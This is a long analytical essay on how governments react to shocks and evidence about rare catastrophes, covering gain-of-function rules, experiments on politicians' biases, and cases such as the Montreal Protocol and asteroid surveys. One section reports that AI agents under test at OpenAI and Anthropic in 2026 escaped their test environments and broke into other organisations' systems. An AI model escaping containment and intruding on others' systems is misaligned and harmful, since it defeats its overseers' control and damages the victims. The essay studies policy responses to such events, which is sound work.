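A smaller shock had already changed American policy. In the summer of 2014, staff at a government laboratory were exposed to anthrax, another laboratory shipped samples contaminated with bird flu, and officials found forgotten smallpox vials in a refrigerator. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* points out that none of these accidents involved making a virus more dangerous. But about 20 people, mostly academics, had arranged to meet that July to discuss laboratory safety, and reporters telephoned during the meeting.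 Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* quotes a microbiologist who saw a "huge luck element" in the attention the meeting got. The critics had a proposal ready and used the accidents to advance it, and that autumn the Obama administration suspended new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and some coronaviruses.

A review system replaced the suspension in 2017. It let two earlier projects resume and approved a third with changes. Neither the suspension nor the review covered a coronavirus project that the American group EcoHealth Alliance ran with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the later dispute.

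Since Soares wrote, American policy has become much stricter. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a single set of rules for overseeing risky research. On 5 May 2025, the day before the rules were to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, suspended it at home, and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy. The office approved the policy on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

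In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes its terms. The government will not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing one of several results, such as a virus that spreads more easily, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that has only the potential to produce such a result can still be funded after an independent body reviews it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal support for up to five years. The rules were due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

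How much the policy restricts research depends on how reviewers distinguish a substantial risk from a potential one. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. *Gain-of-Function Is Back* (Renz, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the government has built a licensing system rather than a ban. Renz is a partisan opponent of the research, but the review route he objects to does exist.

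Soares's "approximately nothing" is therefore out of date, at least for the United States. His wider point holds up better, because the policy applies mainly to federally funded work, leaves privately funded work to a committee that will consider further steps, and does not bind other countries. It also came more than six years after the pandemic began.

### The dispute over the pandemic's origin

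A partisan quarrel helped produce this result. In early 2020 leading scientific institutions and newspapers dismissed the idea of a laboratory leak as a conspiracy theory. By 2021 the idea had become respectable, and many Republicans believed that scientists had covered it up. According to The New Atlantis, Americans' views on the virus's origin now divide along party lines. Most scientists still favour a natural origin, while several agencies, including the CIA, lean towards a leak with low or moderate confidence.

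Trump's second administration gave power to people with strong views on the matter, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who had written *The Wuhan Cover-Up*. The new policy appeared just as a Senate committee was preparing to question Anthony Fauci, whose institute had helped fund the Wuhan laboratory, according to *Trump Bans Most But Not All 'Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research'*, a partisan account by tdefender that welcomes the restrictions.

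Controls were tightening before Trump returned, so partisanship cannot explain everything. The 2024 rules came from a Democratic administration and an expert panel, and in September 2024 a Senate committee gave bipartisan backing to a bill that would take funding decisions on this research away from the NIH. Partisanship more plausibly explains why the government moved from closer oversight to prohibition. As with Iraq, the shock strengthened people who already distrusted the existing policy, though here they had to win an election before they could change it.

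A careful analyst could have assessed the risk of laboratory accidents without settling the pandemic's origin. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, that it killed 27 million people, and that such an accident could have happened at any time in the past 50 years. The expected toll is then 54,000 deaths a year, a strong reason for caution. But this figure includes accidents with unaltered viruses collected from animals, and a ban on gain-of-function work would not prevent those accidents.

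### After the AI break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Unlike the origin of COVID-19, the cause was not in dispute, because the companies admitted it. The main American responses in the following months were these:

| Date | Response | Was it already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the House | New, though probably drafted earlier |
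| 3 September | House bill on security standards for AI agents | New |
| Second week of September | Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | New |
| 10 September | Reports of Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill | New |
| 15 September | Ten House members ask their leaders to pass AI bills | The bills they named were already pending |
| 29 September | White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with six companies | New |
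| 1 October | Senate bill on liability for hacking by AI agents | New, but close to Hawley's older campaigns |

Other measures that might look like responses had earlier origins. The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a date the EU had set in 2024. The draft that became the FRONTIER Act was circulating in Congress in June. California, New York and Illinois had passed AI safety laws before the laws' sponsors jointly called the break-ins "a warning shot to us all" on 4 September. In their letter, described in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the sponsors asked the companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify.

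The Kill Switch Act shows how quickly a prepared group can move. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI said it was investigating a cyber incident (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down a dangerous model, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Several AI safety groups endorsed it. The bill is so detailed that its drafters probably began work before OpenAI's announcement.

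It also fits the incident only loosely. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into another company, and an official can't order a company to stop an attack that nobody has noticed. Two other proposals are closer to what went wrong. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a September bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would set security standards for agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports a proposal by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents. Liability would give companies a reason to look for such failures themselves.

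The letter from the ten House members is closest to Kingdon's picture of people with proposals looking for a problem to attach them to. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* lists bills that the group wanted to advance. One would make developers publish information about their training data. Another, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would do nothing to keep an agent inside a test.

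The break-ins may not have been the main cause of the Senate talks. According to people cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were responding largely to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned about the technology. His warning might have attracted less notice without the break-ins, so the two causes are hard to separate.

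None of this produced a binding federal law before the midterm elections. On 14 September Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". The House then began its election recess a day early, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports. Two weeks later the president signed the Accord, which suited advisers and companies that preferred self-regulation. Unlike the attacks of 11 September 2001, the break-ins killed nobody. The people with binding proposals in 2026 were also mostly members of Congress, who needed votes, time and a presidential signature, whereas those who wanted war with Iraq after the 2001 attacks held the vice presidency and the top posts at the Pentagon.

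According to the Kill Switch Act's sponsors, the Commerce Department had already used binding export controls before OpenAI's disclosure. It restricted access to two Anthropic models because of what they could do in cyberattacks. If that account is right, evidence about the models' abilities led to a stronger federal measure than the break-ins did.

A deadlier incident might have a larger effect, but there is no record from which to estimate it. A simulation can't fill the gap, because its output isn't evidence of how legislators would behave. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that simulate policymaking against the record of real measures. The simulator scored 0.89 out of 1 at predicting which measures passed, given the events that preceded each one. A simple rule based only on which country or state was deciding scored 0.86.

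## How politicians take in evidence about risk

After a shock, politicians still have to interpret the evidence, and many already know what they hope to find. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports what one already wants to believe. It leads a minister to get the facts wrong, whereas a minister who neglects disaster prevention to win votes may understand them perfectly well. Since 2014 researchers have run randomised experiments with serving politicians to test whether better evidence corrects motivated reasoning.

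### Reading a table about schools

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take a survey for *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), and 954 did. Danish councils run schools and care for the elderly, and the parties have argued for decades about whether private companies should provide such services. The researchers first asked councillors for their views on that question. They later showed some councillors this table of invented figures and asked which school performed better.

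| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

Some councillors saw figures in which a public school had more satisfied parents but a private school had a higher satisfaction rate, 84% against 77%. Others saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, or with the schools named only A and B. A parallel test used road maintenance instead of schools.

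When the suppliers had neutral names, about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. With the labels, councillors whose views most favoured the right answer found it 84% to 98% of the time, while those whose views most opposed it found it only 38% to 61% of the time. The difference was statistically clear in three of the four comparisons. Poor arithmetic can't explain it, because the sums were the same in every version.

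Other explanations are more charitable than motivated reasoning. A councillor who knows a lot about public schools might reasonably distrust one small table, although the question told councillors to use only the information in front of them. Others may have skipped the arithmetic and picked the label they liked. A council that votes on a misread table gets the same result whatever the reason for the misreading.

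Another part of the survey tested whether more evidence would help councillors reach the right answer. They compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five lines of figures that all favoured the same provider. When the figures favoured the private provider, the gap in correct answers between the councillors who most and least liked that conclusion grew from 28 percentage points with one line to 50 with five.

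The extra figures did not help the councillors who most needed them, but the experiment did not establish that the figures did any harm. The gap grew mainly because councillors who liked the right answer became better at finding it, while those who disliked it changed little. The increase was statistically clear only with five lines and only when the private provider was better.

Dahlmann and Petersen are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that evidence eventually changes political attitudes, because few Danish politicians could deny unambiguous facts for years and keep their credibility. Their example is global warming. This hope is reasonable where measurements accumulate every year, but there are no such measurements for a catastrophe that has never happened.

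### Making politicians explain themselves

Requiring people to justify a judgment usually makes them more careful. Psychologists have found that it reduces several kinds of bias, mostly in experiments with students and other members of the public. Christensen and Moynihan tested this effect on Danish councillors and a sample of Danish citizens, using a similar table about care for the elderly.

When they were not asked to give reasons, councillors and citizens were biased to a similar degree. Councillors identified the better provider 92% of the time when they liked the answer most and 57% when they liked it least. In a separate task, 718 councillors chose which information to look at, so the researchers could measure their effort. Both groups worked harder when they expected to justify their answers. Being asked for reasons made citizens rely less on their prior attitudes but made councillors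 rely on them more.

Politicians have more to lose than most people by changing their minds in public, since opponents and supporters will notice, and they are practised at defending a position. When asked for reasons, they may therefore defend the position they already hold. If so, committee hearings and parliamentary debates, which are supposed to expose weak arguments, could strengthen this bias instead.

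Fact-checking differs from a demand for reasons because it penalises false statements, whereas a politician can meet a demand for reasons with a good argument for a false claim. Before the 2012 election, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to American state legislators warning them of the damage that a bad rating from fact-checkers could do. Those who received the letters were less likely to get such a rating. However, fact-checkers need a claim they can check, and a minister who says that a catastrophe is very unlikely will almost never be proved wrong while she is in office.

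### Old losses and familiar plans

Politicians might also make the same mistakes that psychologists find in everyone else. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the same decision problems to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to several thousand citizens of those countries. Two of the researchers wrote in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018) that they met the politicians in person and had them answer on tablets or laptops.

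One problem concerned sunk costs, meaning money already spent that no decision can recover. A government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and got back either $450 million or $300 million. The department in charge wanted another $100 million, which it predicted would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Of 382 politicians, 84% voted to extend the programme, compared with 71% of citizens, according to the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

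Sheffer and his colleagues read this as a stronger tendency to spend more because of money already lost. But anyone who believed the department's forecast should have voted yes, since the government would spend $100 million and receive $150 million or $300 million, depending on the shortfall. Even if failure meant losing the whole $100 million, the extension was worth trying if the chance of success was above two in three with the smaller shortfall, or one in three with the larger. The size of the past loss made no significant difference to the politicians' votes, and every version of the question included a loss. Politicians were more willing than citizens to continue a struggling programme, but this may be because they had more faith in the department's forecast.

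A cleaner experiment tested attachment to the status quo by asking politicians to choose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% of each. The researchers randomly described one of the two as existing policy. When the first plan had that description, 69% of politicians chose it, compared with 34% when the second plan had it. Overall, 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens chose whichever plan was described as existing policy. That difference is small enough to be chance, although the paper's abstract lists status quo bias among the ways in which politicians are worse than citizens.

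The problem that most resembled a catastrophe was a well-known puzzle about an epidemic. In its usual form, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. The expected number of deaths is 400 either way. Researchers describe the outcomes to some people as lives saved and to others as deaths. Among 154 politicians, 41% chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 80% when they read about deaths. Among citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%. An adviser's choice of wording may therefore influence a health minister's decision even when the outcomes described are the same.

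The politicians were also impatient. Given a choice between $10 million to build a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years, they wanted about $14.3 million on average to wait. That implies a discount rate of roughly 27% a year, at which a benefit ten years away is worth about one eleventh of the same benefit today. Citizens asked for about the same amount, but half of them answered this series of choices consistently, compared with 70% of politicians.

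Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, combined 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, he concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. This makes the much larger body of research on ordinary people more useful for understanding politicians. There are exceptions, however, such as how the two groups respond when they have to give reasons.

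### When research changed policy

Politicians sometimes act on research. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and three colleagues, reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In another, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about earlier studies, which had found that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Learning of this research made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

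This is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because the municipalities had to act. But reminder letters are cheap, bring in money before the next election and offend no party. Many mayors probably hadn't heard of them. The Danish councillors, by contrast, were reading about an issue they had campaigned on.

A government may not adopt a change even when its own trial finds that it works. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their messages to residents. The cities adopted the change in only 27% of cases, and how well it had worked made little difference. They kept about two-thirds of the changes to letters they already sent, but only about one in eight of the messages that were new. A city has to find staff and money to keep sending a new message, whereas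 an existing letter goes out anyway. This is much like the organisational routine that Allison described, and it can happen without any politician being biased.

Legislators respond to information too. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly gave members of a state legislature policy research on pending bills. He concluded from this and related work that staff briefings can affect the positions legislators take. Legislators also learn from one another. According to an interview published by the Niskanen Center, when members join a new committee in the middle of a term, the colleagues who usually sponsor bills with them start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. A well-informed member may therefore influence legislators more than a report sent to everybody.

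### Stories and facts in emails about AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the largest experiment on politicians and AI policy, which took place in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. An AI policy think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators for the study. Each office received one of six randomly assigned messages, with an invitation to a webinar for legislators that December.

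Some messages told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type presented AI either as a matter of economic and technological competition or as an ethical problem. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about the growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him.

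The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, but these two effects did not differ significantly. Ethical messages did as well as economic ones among legislators of both parties. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

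These percentages are relative changes. If, for example, 50 in every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control message, 64 would have engaged with the expert version and 67 with the story, a difference of three. An extra click costs an advocacy group almost nothing, so even a small increase may be worth having.

A click is also weak evidence of influence, because it might come from an assistant, or from a legislator who opens the fact sheet, disagrees with it and closes it. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their opinion or sponsored a bill. Pugel, Long and colleagues note in *Profiles of policymaker engagement with scientific communication* that there is little research on what legislators do with their email in general, and even less on emails about science. Schiff and Schiff did show that experts have no special advantage in getting attention when the subject is technical.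 Their messages did not test how legislators react to the risk of catastrophe, since the stories concerned a rivalry between nations and an injustice to one man.

AI has become much more political since then. To find out what makes an issue partisan, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and studied debates over laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). They describe early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and identify four possible triggers of division. The survey covers fewer than one in fifty state legislators, and it is not an experiment. If positions on AI become part of party identity, the Danish results suggest that legislators will read the evidence less accurately. In those experiments, politicians showed bias about both roads and schools, while ordinary citizens showed it only about schools, the more heated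 subject.

Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a conjoint experiment on AI, conducted with Chung and Kim in South Korea's National Assembly and presented in 2025. Participants in such an experiment choose between packages of rules whose features vary at random. Their choices can reveal which rules they prefer, but not whether evidence about a danger would change that preference.

### From one legislator to a cabinet

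Most of these experiments deal with schools, taxes and loans. The Danish councillors, few of whom were full-time politicians, knew that the figures were invented and that their answers had no consequences. The epidemic puzzle is about mass death, but it gives exact probabilities, which no minister has for an engineered virus or a new AI model.

Higher stakes could improve or worsen politicians' judgment. A minister deciding about a real epidemic has advisers who would point out a mistake in a table, and good reason to listen to them, but she may also have tied her reputation to one answer. Researchers cannot test this by randomly assigning governments to real catastrophes.

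Groups usually make these decisions, and a majority vote can either correct individual mistakes or make them worse. Suppose eleven ministers vote on which of two safety programmes works better, and each independently has a 75% chance of reading the evidence correctly, about the rate for the Danish tables with neutral names. The majority will be right 97% of the time. If all eleven belong to a party that dislikes the correct answer, and each has only a 45% chance of finding it, the majority will be right 37% of the time. Real ministers talk before they vote, so one who spots the error can persuade the others, unless the leader responds as Khrushchev did when Mikoyan warned about the palm trees.

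### Presidents, films and a novel

Other evidence comes from anecdotes about presidents who saw a film or read a novel and then changed policy. The stakes were real, but there is no control group. The anecdotes are also a biased selection, because people don't repeat stories about films that had no resemblance to later policy. Ronald Reagan watched several hundred films as president, so a few were bound to resemble something his government later did.

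On 4 June 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan described the plot at a meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

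Kaplan's account supports the claim that the film led to the question. It is plausible that the question led to the directive, but this is an inference. Officials had known about the danger for years. The engineer Willis Ware had chaired a Pentagon panel that warned of it in 1970, and the directive replaced one on protecting communications that President Carter had issued in 1977. Ware had also advised the writers of *WarGames*, so an expert's warning reached the president through a story. This is a reason not to treat stories and expertise as rivals.

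In October 1983 Reagan saw *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, before its broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", and concluded that the country must keep a deterrent and that there must never be a nuclear war. He had believed both for years. In November 1981 he had also proposed abolishing the class of nuclear missiles that his 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union abolished, a treaty that some accounts credit to the film. Six weeks after he saw the film, new American missiles arrived in West Germany as planned. He was also briefed that autumn on the actual American plan for nuclear war, so the film is not the only possible cause of any change in his mood.

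Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's 1997 novel about a terrorist who attacks New York with an engineered virus. *The New York Times* reported in 1998 that the book had alarmed him and that he had asked officials whether such an attack was plausible. That April he met a group of scientists to discuss the threat, and in May he announced a plan that included stockpiling medicines and vaccines. His government had been working to counter chemical and biological terrorism since 1995, when a Japanese cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and Congress had passed a law in 1996 to train local emergency workers. The novel therefore did not start this programme, though it may well have made biological weapons more prominent within it.

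The case that a film influenced policy is weakest for Joe Biden. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is an AI that has escaped human control, at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about, but he did not say it changed the order. The White House had announced on 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, that it was already developing an executive order on AI. Drafts from before and after the viewing would show whether the order changed.

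## Cases in which governments acted on the analysis

A few governments have dealt with rare or distant dangers roughly as a policy analyst would have advised. For these cases to refute the claim that other motives drive such decisions, the analysis must have reached the people who decided, and it must be probable that they would have chosen differently without it.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and they later agreed to phase CFCs out.

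Cass Sunstein, one of the two scholars who described availability cascades, argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that a domestic cost-benefit analysis largely explains American support for the treaty. He cites these estimates by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | All countries follow the treaty | The United States makes the same cuts alone |
|---|---|---|
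| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million Americans to die of it by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their use of CFCs. The estimated benefits were about 170 times the costs, so the treaty would have been worthwhile even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold. The total depends on how heavily the analysts discounted deaths a century away. A benefit in 100 years counts for about one-seventh of its value at a discount rate of 2% a year and about 1/870 at 7%, a difference that could by itself eliminate most of the margin between benefits and costs.

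In 1987 the White House budget office opposed deep cuts in chlorofluorocarbons, and the EPA favoured them. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either the EPA's or the industry's cost estimate. One senior participant called the study "a major break" in the dispute.

Reiner Grundmann, a professor of science and technology studies at the University of Nottingham, challenged Sunstein's account in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012). The order of events gives some reason to doubt that account, because the Council's study helped to save a policy that already existed. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and had supported international controls since 1983. Its negotiators had proposed deep cuts before the study, and the Senate voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan to keep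 to that position.

Other things favoured the treaty. In 1985 scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which gave the public something to picture. Skin cancer was a familiar disease, and surgeons removed a skin cancer from Reagan's nose that same year. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had dismissed the theory in the 1970s as "purely speculative", but in 1986 it supported an international limit. Sunstein thinks that public relations probably influenced the company, since CFCs were not especially profitable, and that it saw a chance to beat foreign rivals in selling substitutes.

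The Montreal Protocol went further than DuPont had asked, requiring a 50% cut in CFCs rather than a freeze. But Europe's behaviour suggests that industry had a great deal of influence. European governments could read the same scientific papers, yet they resisted controls for years. Britain, home of the large producer Imperial Chemical Industries, led the resistance. Britain's position softened after the company saw that it could sell substitutes too.

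Without the Council's economic study, the United States might have settled for the freeze the Europeans wanted. Governments would probably have tightened such a treaty a few years later, after further research confirmed that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. There would have been no treaty to negotiate without the chemists' warning, so the scientific analysis was much harder to replace than the economic one.

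Sunstein compares this case with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States refused to ratify. Prominent studies suggested that Kyoto would cost the country more than it gained. But American industry also fought Kyoto, so analysis and lobbying favored the same decision in both cases, and the comparison can't separate their effects. In a reply to Sunstein, Magraw (2008), the president of the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that a much broader set of activities causes climate change than ozone depletion. A refrigerator manufacturer can switch to another gas, but giving up fossil fuels would affect almost every industry.

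### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for any other country to do the same. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines how his administration made this decision.

Nixon had ordered a review that May, at the request of his defense secretary, Melvin Laird. The departments of State and Defense, the intelligence agencies and the president's science advisers contributed. The options ranged from a full arsenal to defensive research only. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the weapons. Their critics replied that germs take days to work and spread unpredictably with the wind, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Nixon heard the arguments at a National Security Council meeting a week before his announcement.

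The public version of this case was somewhat misleading. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker notes that secret American field trials had shown biological weapons could kill on a vast scale. He finds it plausible that officials feared the spread of a "poor man's atomic bomb" to hostile countries, and that Nixon wanted those countries to think such weapons were useless. If so, the decision still followed from an analysis of American interests, because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains little from a cheap weapon that its weaker enemies could copy.

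Nixon also gained politically. Tucker names the Vietnam War as another likely factor, because critics at home and abroad were attacking the United States for spraying herbicides there. The renunciation earned praise and did not restrict herbicides or tear gas. The Senate did not approve the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, until 1974, partly because of a dispute over whether the ban covered herbicides and tear gas.

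Nixon could have won praise by promising never to use biological weapons first, while keeping the stockpile. He went further, which suggests that the review influenced how much he gave up, though perhaps not his wish to make a gesture. He also had little to fear from those who lost by the decision, because the programme was a small part of the army's work, no large industry depended on it, and the military chiefs kept their chemical and nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union went on to expand its own programme in secret, so the decision reduced the danger less than Nixon's audience may have supposed.

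### The asteroid survey

The American search for asteroids is a rare case of a government spending money to guard against a catastrophe that nobody has ever seen. Astronomers made the case for a search in a 1992 report. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which could kill people all over the world. It reached the target in 2010, according to SciTechDaily.

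A comet's collision with Jupiter helped win support for the survey. Its fragments struck in July 1994 and left dark marks as large as the Earth, and that same month a House committee asked NASA for a plan. But the survey offered politicians little to boast about and cost only a few million dollars a year. Astronomers would have found some of the asteroids anyway, but Congress would probably not have paid for a systematic search without their calculations.

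The search for smaller objects has gone much worse. In 2003 a NASA study team estimated that finding 90% of those more than 140 metres wide, which are large enough to destroy a city, would cost between $236 million and $397 million, and that the benefits would greatly exceed the cost. Congress made the target law in 2005, with a deadline of 2020, but created no new programme to fund it. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* puts progress at 43% and estimates that finishing would take another 30 years at the current rate.

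For most of this time, astronomers relied on ground-based telescopes, which easily miss dark objects and can't look close to the Sun, as Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* explains. NASA is now building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to detect the asteroids' heat, and an October update from NASA (2026) described work on its sunshade. In 2021 Live Science reported a planned launch in 2026. NASA then cut the project's budget to pay for other missions, and its *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) now gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. The telescope should reach the 90% target within ten years of launch, which would be about 17 years late.

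A rough calculation suggests one reason for the difference. Suppose that a kilometre-sized asteroid strikes once in 500,000 years and kills a billion people, an average of 2,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that a $50 million survey finds 90% of these asteroids, that its catalogue stays useful for a century, and that a warning always leaves time to deflect the asteroid. The survey then saves 180,000 expected lives at about $280 each. If the smaller objects not yet found kill an average of three people a year, and a $1.2 billion telescope finds nearly all of them, each life saved over a century costs about $4 million.

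American agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so both projects pass a cost-benefit test. But the first was so cheap that hardly anyone had a reason to object, while the second had to compete with other spacecraft that scientists and contractors supported.

### Giving up what few people want

Some writers on AI conclude from cases like these that governments give up only what few people want. In the 2022 debate about warning shots, one participant attributed the idea to the researcher Anders Sandberg and gave chemical weapons, CFCs and human cloning as examples. Chemical weapons are of limited use against a modern army with protective equipment, and by 2023 the countries that had declared stockpiles had destroyed them all under international inspection.

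This explanation can easily become circular, because whenever a government gives something up, an observer can say that nobody really wanted it. Companies earned billions of dollars from CFCs, and a person asked in 1975 whether the world wanted refrigerators and spray cans would surely have said yes. Only after chemists had found a substitute did it become clear that people wanted the cooling rather than the gas. A fair test would have to measure demand before the ban, including how much people would pay to avoid switching to the next best alternative.

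Nuclear weapons are the hard case because many governments have wanted them. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and others began work on weapons or came close to it, and then stopped.

Analysis played some part in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. After China's first test in October 1964, a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, advised President Johnson to do far more to stop other countries from acquiring them. Johnson put the report aside at first, partly because it conflicted with a plan to share nuclear weapons with NATO allies, but his government later negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two superpowers also had an interest in keeping the number of nuclear-armed states small, and the means to enforce it. In the 1970s the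 United States threatened to withdraw support from South Korea unless it gave up its nuclear weapons programme, and in 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a reactor.

A stronger country can make a government give up something it wants very much by worsening the consequences of pursuing it. This is an exception to the "few want it" explanation, but it is less encouraging for anyone hoping that the leading countries will restrain themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union asked other countries to forgo nuclear weapons while building tens of thousands of warheads themselves.

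### Muehlhauser's question and Gwern's parable

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether the world's "elite decision-makers" would handle the creation of human-level AI well without special efforts by people worried about it. He outlined an argument for hope and credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. Under this argument, powerful people will probably take precautions if there are visible signs that such AI is coming, as they did with asteroids. They also have selfish reasons to do so, since an uncontrolled AI would threaten them and their families.

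Muehlhauser was not reassured, writing that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning. He put the chance that no visible signs would come first at more than 10%, and thought any precautions elites did take would probably be inadequate. One reader objected that selfishness would not help, because a country that slows down bears the full loss of money and prestige while everyone shares the benefit, as with climate change. A more optimistic reader noted that governments had used only two nuclear weapons in war despite building thousands. Muehlhauser asked for historical cases that resembled AI, and readers have disagreed ever since about which ones do.

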